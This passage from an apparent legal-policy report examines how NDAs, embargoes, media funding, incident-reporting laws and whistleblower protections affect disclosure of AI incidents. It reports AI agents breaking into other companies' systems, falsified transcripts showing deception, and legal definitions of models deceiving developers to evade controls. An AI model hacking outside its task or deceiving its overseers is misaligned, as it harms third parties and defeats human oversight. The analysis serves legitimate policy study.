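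Anthropic's other large computing contracts appear to give suppliers less freedom to end them. Infobae, citing Data Center Dynamics, reports that the contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable unless a serious breach goes uncorrected. If one of its models attacked another company from rented machines, Anthropic might be in breach of the provider's usage rules. But Anthropic has less reason to hide the attack if it can keep the contract by fixing the problem.

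## Journalists and media companies

Google confirmed the Gemini break-ins only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. A newspaper can publish facts that an evaluator or a cloud provider has promised to keep secret, but AI developers have contracts with the media too. They pay publishers for articles, buy advertisements and fund newsrooms, and OpenAI owns a daily talk show.

| Contract | Who makes the promise | What breaking it may cost |
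|---|---|---|
| A source's NDA | The employee, contractor or evaluator who talks to a reporter | A job, damages and sometimes an injunction |
| An embargo or NDA in return for early access | The journalist, and often the journalist's employer | Damages, and no invitation to the next briefing |
| A licensing deal | The publisher | The payments, and possibly a lawsuit |
| Sponsorship or a grant | The programme, newsroom or nonprofit that takes the money | The rest of the money |
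| Employment at a media company the developer owns | The staff | A job |

An embargo is a promise not to publish something before an agreed time. Embargoes and NDAs restrict speech directly. Payments to an outlet usually restrict it indirectly, much like termination for convenience in an evaluator's contract. The outlet can publish the story but knows that the payments may then stop.

### When a journalist makes a promise

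American courts can hold a newspaper to a promise even without a written contract. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Cohen v. Cowles Media Company* (1991). In 1982 Dan Cohen, who was working with a Republican campaign for governor of Minnesota, gave two newspapers court records about a candidate on the rival ticket. Reporters from both papers promised not to name him. Their editors published his name anyway, and his employer fired him the same day.

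A jury awarded Cohen $200,000 for his losses and $500,000 in punitive damages. An appeals court overturned the punitive damages. Minnesota's Supreme Court then overturned the rest because it thought the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the press ruled out his claim.

The US Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four, as MTSU's *Cohen v. Cowles Media Co* notes. The case depended on a rule called promissory estoppel. American Journalism Review's *A Source May Hit You With Estoppel* explains that a person who uses a promise to get someone to act must keep it if breaking it would be unjust. The rule applies to everyone in Minnesota, so the majority saw no reason to exempt newspapers. It called the limits that a newspaper accepts by making a promise "self-imposed". The Court sent the case back to Minnesota's court to decide whether Cohen had proved his claim, and did not restore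 the $200,000.

The dissenting judges wanted to give more weight to what the newspapers had published. Justice Blackmun would have allowed a penalty for truthful speech only if the state had an interest "of the highest order", and Justice Souter would have considered how important the information was to public debate. A reporter who broke an embargo to warn people about a dangerous model would have a good defence under either approach. Under the majority's approach, her best hope would be to persuade a jury that enforcing the promise would be unjust.

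*Cohen* concerned a source's name, but its reasoning should extend to embargoes and to NDAs that journalists sign. The majority added that if a contract set the damages in advance, paying them would be just a cost of acquiring the news. Without an agreed sum, a developer would have to show a loss. Cohen could because he had lost his job, but a developer whose product announcement appeared two days early might find it difficult. The reporter may worry more about losing access to later briefings, which a developer can withdraw without going to court.

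Suppose a reporter accepts an embargoed briefing on a model that a developer will release on Thursday. During the briefing, a researcher mentions that the model broke into another company's systems during a test. If she publishes this before Thursday, she breaks her promise. She could call the other company, and if it independently tells her about the break-in, she can probably report its account. A standard NDA would allow that, but an embargo agreed in a two-line email may have no exceptions, so she would need to know exactly what she had promised.

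A journalist under an embargo that ends on Thursday can publish then, but an NDA might require her to keep the developer's information secret for years.

### When a journalist has promised nothing

A contract normally binds only the people who agree to it. If an engineer breaks an NDA by sending a reporter the log of an AI incident, the reporter hasn't breached a contract, because she never promised the developer anything. *Cohen* gives the developer no claim against her either.

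A developer might argue that nobody should publish material that a source obtained illegally. The Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). In 1993 an unknown person intercepted a mobile phone call between two officials of a Pennsylvania teachers' union. One of them said that if the school board didn't offer more money, they would have to go to board members' homes and "blow off their front porches". The head of a taxpayers' group found a tape of the call in his mailbox and gave it to Frederick Vopper, a radio commentator, who played it on his show.

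The officials sued Vopper and others under wiretapping laws that forbid people to disclose a call they know, or have reason to know, was illegally intercepted. The Court accepted that the defendants had broken those laws, but ruled six to three that the First Amendment protected them. They had played no part in the interception, they had obtained the tape lawfully, and the call concerned a matter of public importance.

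The ruling is narrow, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press emphasises. Two of the six justices in the majority, Breyer and O'Connor, joined partly because the call raised a threat to people's safety, and the majority needed their votes. The Court also left open whether the same protection covers trade secrets. A report that a model broke into a hospital would be fairly similar to the union tape. A leaked description of the model's architecture would be much riskier to publish, even if it helped readers understand the break-in.

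Breyer's separate opinion helps reporters somewhat with this problem. He cited a legal guide, according to which trade secret law permits disclosures relevant to public health or safety, and an appeals court ruling that a non-disclosure agreement was not binding with regard to criminal activity. The case was about a wiretap, so neither citation settles how a court would treat a leak from an AI developer.

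The reporter's own conduct also matters. *Bartnicki* protected people who had nothing to do with the illegal recording. A reporter who helped an engineer copy files from a company's computers couldn't claim to be uninvolved. Many cases fall in between, because reporters routinely ask employees for information their employers want kept secret. Neither decision settles whether a developer could sue a reporter for persuading an employee to break a contract.

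The engineer is in a much weaker position, because she signed the NDA. The Court's majority in *Bartnicki* wrote that the normal way to deter unlawful conduct is to punish the person who engages in it, which here would mean the developer pursuing the engineer. After The Information reported on the design of OpenAI's Astra model, OpenAI looked for the leak among its own staff.

Under *Cohen*, an engineer may be able to sue if a reporter promises her anonymity and then names her. But her employer could still identify her by checking who opened a document, and any damages from the newspaper may come long after she has lost her job.

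### What publishers sell to developers

In May 2024 News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, agreed to license its journalism to OpenAI. Columbia Journalism Review's *Licensing deals, litigation raise raft of familiar questions* (2024) puts the reported price at $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products. That averages $50 million a year. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that News Corp has since signed a deal with Meta worth up to $50 million a year.

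Most publishers can't expect anything like that. The Information reported that some of OpenAI's offers started at $1 million, which disappointed the publishers that received them. The Associated Press, which signed the first of OpenAI's deals in 2023, reportedly won the right to reset its terms if another publisher got better ones.

Deals between AI developers and publishers commonly let a chatbot draw on the publisher's articles when it answers questions, and give the publisher technology for building its own products. The terms are harder to find than the partners' names. Columbia Journalism Review notes that news organisations that take money from technology platforms usually sign NDAs about it. Such an NDA covers the business arrangement and needn't stop a reporter from writing about the developer, but it does stop readers from finding out whether another clause might restrict that reporting.

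Axios has described part of its three-year agreement with OpenAI, announced in January 2025. OpenAI pays to start local newsletters, 13 so far, and gives Axios staff free use of its tools. In return, OpenAI may train its models on Axios's free coverage. An OpenAI spokesperson told Columbia Journalism Review for *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026) that the other terms are confidential. They include how much OpenAI pays and whether Axios has given up the right to sue OpenAI.

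Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, said the company's deal with OpenAI is "silent" on editorial independence because both sides took it for granted. If the deal has no term on this, OpenAI has no right under it to interfere in editorial decisions, but Axios also has no specific promise to invoke if OpenAI complains about a story and then lets the agreement lapse.

None of these deals is publicly known to let the developer cancel because of the outlet's coverage. The contracts are confidential, so this is only weak evidence that no such clause exists. But a developer would have little use for one, because it would be embarrassing if it leaked and declining to renew would have much the same effect.

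### Terms that limit lawsuits

A developer's contract can also restrict a publisher's right to go to court. On 10 November 2026 OpenAI published terms for ChatGPT Business Hub, a service that shows businesses how often their websites appear in ChatGPT and how many people click on them. Publishers want this information because they have largely had to estimate it.

Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that, according to lawyers, a publisher that accepted the original terms might have given up certain claims against OpenAI, including claims over articles published before it signed up. The terms also sent disputes to private arbitration unless the business opted out within 30 days. OpenAI changed the wording on 18 November, hours after Digiday first contacted it. A spokesperson said OpenAI had not intended the old version to cover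 such claims. Gary Kibel, a lawyer who advises media companies, called it "incredibly intentional". He thinks the new version still waives some claims related to the service itself but doesn't affect unrelated disputes.

Neither version restricted what a publisher could report about OpenAI. The waiver could still have affected what the public learns, because lawsuits make documents public and arbitration generally does not. Digiday mentions that documents unsealed about two months earlier in the New York Times' copyright case had shown how OpenAI and Microsoft regarded publishers' work. A publisher limited to arbitration might have won compensation without such documents becoming public.

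Some publishers sue AI companies before signing agreements with them. Tobitt reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its case against OpenAI this year by making a commercial agreement with it. Such a settlement may also end the search for documents.

### Grants and advertising

OpenAI also gives newsrooms money without buying their articles. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, Tofel (2026) counts $25 million in cash for US newsrooms over the past few years, far more than Microsoft or Google has given. His count covers OpenAI's own People-First AI Fund and grants through two nonprofits, the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute, but leaves out several large one-off gifts, so the full total is considerably higher. He writes that Anthropic has not yet started funding newsrooms this way.

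Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, discloses that both nonprofits have been his consulting clients. His warnings about the money are more credible because he has some reason to keep those clients happy.

Newsrooms also receive credits, which they can spend only on the developer's products. The first Lenfest programme, which OpenAI and Microsoft funded together, offered $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024), each newspaper received $500,000 to employ an AI specialist for two years on projects to improve its business. Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since promised the same amounts again, this time by itself.

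The American Journalism Project received similar amounts in 2023 and passed grants to 31 local news organisations. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) describes a new two-year deal, which will also give more newsrooms access to ChatGPT's business products. These grants pay mainly for technology and training, so OpenAI has few obvious ways to influence a particular story, but the newsrooms may come to rely on tools they couldn't otherwise afford.

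Tofel trusts editors to stay independent of their funders but thinks larger sums bring greater temptation. He expects the money to stop eventually. In his view, Google largely withdrew its support for news when it sensed too little gratitude and too much enthusiasm for regulation. Google might give a different reason, as Facebook did when it closed its paid news service and blamed low interest among users. A newsroom that loses its funding may never learn whether its reporting was a factor.

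Developers also spend heavily on podcasts. OpenAI bought an estimated $11.2 million of podcast advertising in three months, according to industry figures that TheWrap cites from Bloomberg. At that rate, its spending would match the $25 million in Tofel's count in less than seven months. Sponsors often pay hosts to present advertisements themselves, so a host who criticises ChatGPT may be criticising a product he has just recommended.

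A programme can also end a sponsorship itself. The Ringer, a podcast network owned by Spotify, ended its ChatGPT sponsorship after listeners disliked segments built around the chatbot's answers. Its founder, Bill Simmons, said the segments weren't a fit for his audience. The Ringer mostly covers sport and entertainment, so this case is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a sponsored programme that investigated it.

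Critics of the AI industry also fund journalism. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement, has promised $10 million for AI coverage by the end of 2027. The first grants go to the US broadcaster NPR and include $480,000 for a video podcast called *Machine Gods*, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

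Tarbell also pays the wages of reporters who work for other news organisations. In 2025, one of them wrote an NBC News story about OpenAI's legal threats against nonprofits, including the Future of Life Institute, which is one of Tarbell's funders. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about the funding, not about the reporting, and that NBC then added a note about the connection. Tarbell says it never directs coverage, and people familiar with the arrangement at NBC and two other companies say the companies' own editors supervise the reporters.

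OpenAI had a fair point, because readers should have known about the link from the start. Newsrooms that take money from OpenAI should also tell their readers from the start.

### The talk show that OpenAI bought

OpenAI announced on 2 April 2026 that it had bought TBPN, a live technology programme that runs for three hours every weekday. The price is undisclosed. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) reports that the programme had expected about $5 million in advertising revenue in 2025 and hoped to triple that in 2026, but that its advertising business was to wind down under OpenAI.

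OpenAI (2026) published a message from Fidji Simo, then its chief of applications, promising that TBPN would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions. She wrote that OpenAI was "explicitly protecting" this independence "as part of this agreement". John Coogan, a TBPN host, told viewers that the hosts could say whatever they wanted because the show was live. Sam Altman wrote that he didn't expect them to go easier on OpenAI.

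A written promise is better than Axios's deal, which doesn't include one. But OpenAI hasn't published the wording, so it's unclear who could enforce it. The former owners might be able to, since they presumably signed the agreement, but two of them host the show and would have to sue their employer. Viewers almost certainly couldn't. The show has no advertisers, so it also depends on OpenAI for its budget.

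TBPN reports to Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, and Simo also wanted its staff to help with OpenAI's communications and marketing. If they learn of an unannounced incident through that work, they probably have to keep it secret like any other employee. The promise of editorial independence might let them discuss an incident already made public and criticise OpenAI's handling of it, but it seems unlikely to let them reveal an unannounced one.

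### Whether the money changes coverage

The Wall Street Journal is a useful case because its owner has such a large deal with OpenAI. In late September 2026, more than two years into the five-year agreement, the Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. It later published the fullest account of the three researchers' dismissals. Both stories embarrassed OpenAI, so the deal evidently did not keep the Journal from reporting on these subjects.

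Axios has also published unwelcome stories about OpenAI while taking its money. It has covered claims that ChatGPT contributed to teenagers' suicides, and it reported the possible link between the Hugging Face attack and a system run by the makers of the test. Columbia Journalism Review reports that local reporters in cities where OpenAI helped pay for newsletters have covered disputes over data centres.

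These examples are evidence against the idea that critical coverage stops when a developer pays. They can't rule out milder effects, because readers don't see an editor drop or delay a story or move it to an inside page. The Journal is unusually well placed to resist pressure because it has a wealthy owner and investigative reporting is a large part of its reputation, whereas a newsletter that OpenAI paid to start has more to lose.

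Researchers could look for milder effects by comparing how coverage changed at newspapers that signed deals and at similar newspapers that didn't. Suppose a group of newspapers published 40 critical stories about OpenAI in the year before their deals and 60 in the year after, while similar newspapers without deals went from 40 to 80. The first group published 20 fewer than one might have expected, even though its critical coverage grew.

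Even then, the deals might not be the cause. Newspapers that refuse to sign may have been more hostile to begin with. Some, like the New York Times, are suing the company and so have a financial interest of their own in the dispute. A fair comparison would need to separate these newspapers from those with neither a deal nor a lawsuit.

Readers can take a news outlet's interests into account only if they know about them. The Associated Press ends its reports on OpenAI with a sentence disclosing their licensing agreement. Axios mentions its deal only when a story about OpenAI concerns the media business. An Axios employee told Columbia Journalism Review anonymously that the lack of transparency had made some reporters uneasy. Readers can hardly decide for themselves whether the coverage is biased, as VandeHei thinks they can, if most of the stories don't mention the deal.

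Grants are easier to overlook because they often pass through a nonprofit. In 2024 the New York news site The City used ChatGPT to map the neighbourhoods it covered, but its article didn't mention its grant from an American Journalism Project programme funded by OpenAI. Tofel advises newsrooms that build AI tools with such grants to name both the AI company and the nonprofit.

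## When the law overrides a promise of silence

Legislators and courts can limit a promise of confidentiality in several ways. A duty to report requires someone to disclose an incident even if they promised not to. A protected right to speak lets someone choose whether to disclose and forbids certain people to punish them for disclosing. A rule that makes a confidentiality clause unenforceable stops a developer from winning a lawsuit over the disclosure, though the developer can still refuse to work with the speaker again.

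Contracts usually make an exception for disclosures that the law requires. That exception would cover a duty to report but not a right to speak, so an evaluator that wants to use such a right has to rely on the law rather than the contract.

### Duties to report an incident

| Law | Who must report | To whom | How fast | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people face imminent death or serious injury | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
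| RAISE Act (New York, from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Nothing directly from the report |
| AI Act (EU) | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Nothing directly from the report |

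The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a model, or begun to, with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
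- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

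The report needs only the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The Office of Emergency Services may pass the report to other parts of the state or federal government, but must first consider trade secrets and security. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue risks a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

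New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act aligns some key definitions with California's but sets a much shorter reporting deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that developers have 24 hours to notify a suitable authority, such as a law enforcement agency, of incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

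The EU's duty applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The last category might cover a model that steals personal data, so the EU's definition is probably wider than California's.

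The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily, sets deadlines for the EU AI Act's requirement to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. But the Act generally exempts testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer could therefore argue that it does not have to report an incident involving an unreleased model, at least if the test was meant to stay inside a simulation.

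None of these laws requires an outside evaluator to report an incident at a developer. An evaluator could still file a report, because California and, as IRMI notes, New York accept them from members of the public. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

Older laws put most duties on the affected organisation. Every US state requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). Europe's 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach starts only when the affected organisation learns of the breach, so it may never start if an evaluator and a developer both keep the incident to themselves.

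Merken and Scarcella add that companies listed on US stock markets must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. This is the only one of these duties that requires telling the public directly, and it doesn't apply to privately held developers. They found no broad US requirement to disclose alarming behaviour that a developer discovers in testing.

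### Whether OpenAI had to disclose the Hugging Face break-in

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a LawAI commentary, Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude that OpenAI may have had no duty under state law to report that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The laws they consider, California's, New York's and Illinois's SB 315, use the same four categories of incident. Three require actual harm, and nobody died or was injured, so only the category for deceptive models could apply.

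For an incident to fall into that category, the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer. Arnold and Llerena thought this possible but hard to establish from what OpenAI had published by July. The deception must also have occurred outside a test designed to provoke it. They thought OpenAI's test arguably met this condition, because it was meant to measure hacking on a specific task, not to provoke an attack on a real company.

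They were least sure that the incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack caused limited financial damage, and they considered it far from an event that kills 50 people or destroys $1 billion of property.

Evidence that emerged in August somewhat strengthens the case for a duty. The falsified transcripts that METR's investigators found are much clearer evidence of deception than Arnold and Llerena had. The number of agents that joined the attack also makes it easier to argue that the incident showed an increased risk of a large cyberattack. But OpenAI could reply that a break-in with little damage doesn't demonstrate a risk on the scale the law describes, and a court might accept either argument.

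Even if SB 53 applied, it gave OpenAI 15 days to send a short confidential report. OpenAI announced its role within days of discovering it, in more detail than the law requires, so the public would not have learned of it sooner through the reporting duty. Outsiders can't easily find out whether OpenAI also filed a report, because incident reports are exempt from public-records requests.

The law would probably have made no difference to the Gemini break-ins or the messages on the German wiki either. Neither caused any known injury, and there is no public evidence that the models deceived their developers in a way the law covers. If the Gemini incidents had counted, Google would have had to tell the state by about mid-August, but the public might still not have learned of them until 18 September.

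Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that the law requires a developer to know things before it reports that often nobody can tell without an investigation, such as whether a model was deceptive or whether an incident points to a larger danger. They want reports to depend instead on whether an incident is unexpected, shows advanced abilities in a dangerous field or reveals a safety failure. This wider rule would produce more trivial reports, but Arnold and Llerena would keep these short and let companies combine or anonymise some of them. They also want agencies to have the power to investigate, because present laws let even a timely report contain little more than a date and a summary.

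### Protected rights to speak

A person who has no duty to report an incident may still have a right to report it. These rights differ most in whether they cover contractors and in who may receive the report.

| Law | Whom it protects | Audience | Does it protect speaking to the press or an outside group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A developer's employees who work on the risk of critical incidents | The attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company | No |
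| California's general whistleblower law | Employees, but not contractors | Government, law enforcement and certain people inside the company | No |
| Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Any individual, including a contractor | The SEC's staff | No |
| Federal trade-secret immunity, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Any individual, including a contractor | Officials and lawyers in confidence, and courts under seal | No |
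| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, self-employed people and suppliers' staff, among others | The organisation, public authorities and sometimes the public | Public disclosure only, under certain conditions |

California's SB 53 gives its strongest protection to a "covered employee", which the Labor Code (reproduced by FindLaw) defines as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this could mean anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only a handful of people on a safety team. A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law.

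Other employees can rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, if they have reasonable cause to believe that a company has broken the law, which now includes SB 53. An engineer who reasonably believes that her employer failed to report a critical incident would be protected if she told the state, even if she turned out to be wrong.

The two laws treat contracts differently. Section 1102.5 forbids employers to adopt any "rule, regulation, or policy" that stops employees from going to the government, but that provision doesn't mention contracts (Justia, *2024 California Code*, 2024). LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that developers can neutralise whistleblower laws through the agreements they make employees sign. SB 53 expressly bans contracts that prevent protected reports, but only for covered employees.

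If a covered employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. According to the text on FindLaw, she can also ask a court for a quick order against retaliation, and the court must consider whether the developer's conduct would frighten her colleagues. LawAI thinks the state's fine for retaliation, at most $10,000, is too small to deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Damages from a lawsuit could be a larger threat.

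Neither law clearly helps a contractor. An earlier version of SB 53 would have protected contractors as well as employees, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* traces the change to amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that companies were worried about leaks of proprietary information. He thought protecting too many people would lead more of them to use the protection unfairly.

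The newspaper, whose reporting was supported by a grant from the Tarbell Center, compares SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways, which protect contractors who report safety hazards before anyone gets hurt. This is a good argument against SB 53's exclusion of contractors, because those industries have trade secrets too. But the newspaper goes too far when it describes reports made before any harm occurs as unprotected, because SB 53 protects a covered employee who warns of a foreseeable catastrophe. Her difficulty would be showing that she had reason to expect harm on that scale.

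Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises SB 53's exclusion of external auditors in particular. LawAI likewise finds that the law does not protect evaluation companies from retaliation, even if they assist a government investigation.

Some people might argue that they are employees despite their job titles. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one developer over a long period could make this argument in court. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) points out that California defines "employee" broadly and can treat two companies as joint employers, so it suggests that developers check their contracts with outside service providers. The six METR employees with desks and hardware at Anthropic would have a better argument than a company testing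 a model remotely, but METR still employs them.

New York's existing whistleblower law is broader. LawAI notes that it covers contractors and allows reports of serious dangers even when no one has broken the law. New York relies on this older law to protect whistleblowers, and Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists employee whistleblower protections as a feature of SB 53 that the RAISE Act lacks.

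SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede an individual from telling the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It protects people other than employees. In 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities paid an $18 million penalty over agreements that restricted what its clients could volunteer to the SEC. The rule could therefore help an evaluator's employee who knew that a developer had misled investors about an incident. It would not cover reports to other agencies or safety concerns unrelated to investors.

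OpenAI employees invoked federal whistleblower rules in a July 2024 complaint to the SEC about the company's NDAs. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, reports that it isn't publicly known whether the SEC took direct action.

**Trade-secret immunity.** Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), an individual isn't liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers trade secrets included in court filings made under seal. Employers are supposed to mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements with staff and individual contractors. An employer that doesn't may be unable to recover extra damages and legal fees.

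The immunity covers only claims under trade-secret law, so a developer might still sue for breach of an NDA. It also protects individuals and doesn't mention the companies they work for. It doesn't protect a person who gives a model's architecture to a journalist.

The EU Whistleblower Directive requires EU countries to protect people who learn through their work that an organisation may have breached certain EU laws. The AI Act extends this protection to breaches of the Act. The Directive expressly covers self-employed people and anyone working under the direction of a contractor or supplier, which should include an evaluator's staff. It treats cancelling a contract for services early and blacklisting someone across an industry as retaliation. Some protection extends to the company a whistleblower works for, so the Directive addresses an evaluator's fear of losing its client more directly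 than any of the American laws do.

The Directive also allows public disclosure. A person can normally go public if she has reported to an authority and it hasn't taken appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. She doesn't have to wait if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. She also doesn't have to wait if going to an authority would probably lead to retaliation or achieve little. No contract can waive these rights.

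### Whether American law should protect disclosures to outsiders

Charlie Bullock of LawAI knows of no law that protects employees who take information to outside safety groups, and he thinks there probably shouldn't be one, Nolan reports. He was commenting on OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers, but withheld judgement on whether the dismissal was right. The researchers dispute OpenAI's explanation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

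Bullock's statement doesn't include his reasons, but there are some good ones. A public agency can investigate a claim and compel a company to answer it, while a private group can only repeat it. An employee could also choose whichever group was most likely to agree with her, and a secret might reach a competitor before anyone had checked whether the concern was justified.

In its analysis of SB 53, LawAI lists as a limitation that the law does not explicitly protect public disclosure, "even in extreme circumstances where there may be imminent danger". LawAI also doubts that the authorities could do much with a report, because the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and California's attorney general has no clear mandate to step in if the company has broken no law.

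The same problem prompted current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind to publish a letter in 2024 calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. LawAI quotes their complaint that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worry them "are not yet regulated". The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced later, is meant to fill gaps in existing law.

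Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, thinks existing law protects employees better than the letter's signatories feared. Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* reports his view that public-policy exceptions in about 45 states, including California, let employees take some concerns to the authorities even if a company has broken no law. Those exceptions would fill some of the gaps in section 1102.5, but they still wouldn't protect an employee who talks to METR or a newspaper.

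The EU's conditions address much of the worry about leaks, because a person normally has to report to an authority before going public. A similar rule in California could protect someone who warned the public about a continuing danger after the state had done nothing. It's harder to justify protecting an employee who sends an unreleased model's design to a newspaper when a description of the danger would have been enough.

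An outside evaluator falls between a government agency and the press. It can't compel a company to act, but it has usually promised to keep the company's secrets, so giving it information is less risky than giving the same information to a reporter. American law doesn't make this distinction between evaluators and reporters.

### Clauses that a court may refuse to enforce

Network Associates sold McAfee antivirus software under terms that barred customers from publishing reviews or disclosing benchmark results without its consent, a restriction much like Oracle's ban on publishing benchmarks. New York's attorney general sued, and in 2003 a state court ordered the company to stop using the wording.

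The court objected mainly to the deceptive wording. The company had presented the ban under the phrase "rules and regulations", which could make customers think the law itself prohibited them from publishing a review. The ruling would help against a developer that misled ordinary users in a similar way. But it didn't establish that every ban on publishing test results is void, and an evaluator whose lawyers had negotiated such a ban could hardly claim the developer had tricked it.

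Congress went further in the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids terms in standard contracts that prevent individuals from reviewing a company's goods, services or conduct, or penalise them for doing so. The Act also covers a "performance assessment", so a person who tests ChatGPT or Claude through a consumer account and publishes the result could plausibly rely on it. Anthropic's ban on conduct that causes it "reputational harms", for example, might be unenforceable against an honest review.

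The Act covers only contracts with individual customers who had no meaningful chance to negotiate. It excludes contracts with employees and independent contractors, and a company may still protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Almost all of these limits apply to a typical evaluation agreement, so the Act does not cover it. The Act also does not give researchers a right to use methods that the developer has banned, such as bypassing a model's safeguards.

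California also bars employers from requiring employees to keep quiet about working conditions, under a section reproduced in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023). This might help someone describe a dangerous workload on a safety team, but the section isn't intended to let employees disclose trade secrets, and it doesn't cover an outside company.

When two companies have negotiated the contract, the evaluator's main hope is the public-policy doctrine, which lets a court refuse to enforce a promise if the harm to the public clearly outweighs the reasons for enforcing it. Justice Breyer's opinion in the case about the intercepted phone call cited an example similar to the evaluator's problem.

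In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun Well Surveying Co.* (1972), oil producers had hired a company to survey their well and keep the results confidential. The survey showed that the well extended under a neighbour's land, and the company told the neighbour. The producers sued the company for breaking its promise. A federal appeals court refused to enforce the promise, because doing so would have discouraged people from revealing crimes.

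An evaluator that warned a company about a break-in would be in much the same position as the surveyor. In both cases, the client's property had entered someone else's without permission, and the victim didn't know. But the ruling applied Oklahoma law and doesn't bind a court in California. It also dealt with criminal activity, and it's unclear whether anyone commits a crime when a model breaks into a company by itself. Mondaq explains that Britain's computer-misuse law requires a person to have particular knowledge and intent, and that nobody knows how this applies to an autonomous agent. Merken and Scarcella think US prosecutors could argue that a company had recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct.

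The amount of information disclosed also matters. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), an employee who suspected fraud against the government copied tens of thousands of pages from her employer. The federal appeals court that covers California saw some merit in a public-policy exception for whistleblowers, but it still enforced her confidentiality agreement because she had taken far more than she could justify.

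An evaluator also can't be sure that the public-policy doctrine protects it until a court agrees, and by then the evaluator may have spent years and a great deal of money on the case. A small evaluator might therefore stay silent even if its lawyers expected to win.

### The hypothetical evaluator in California and in the EU

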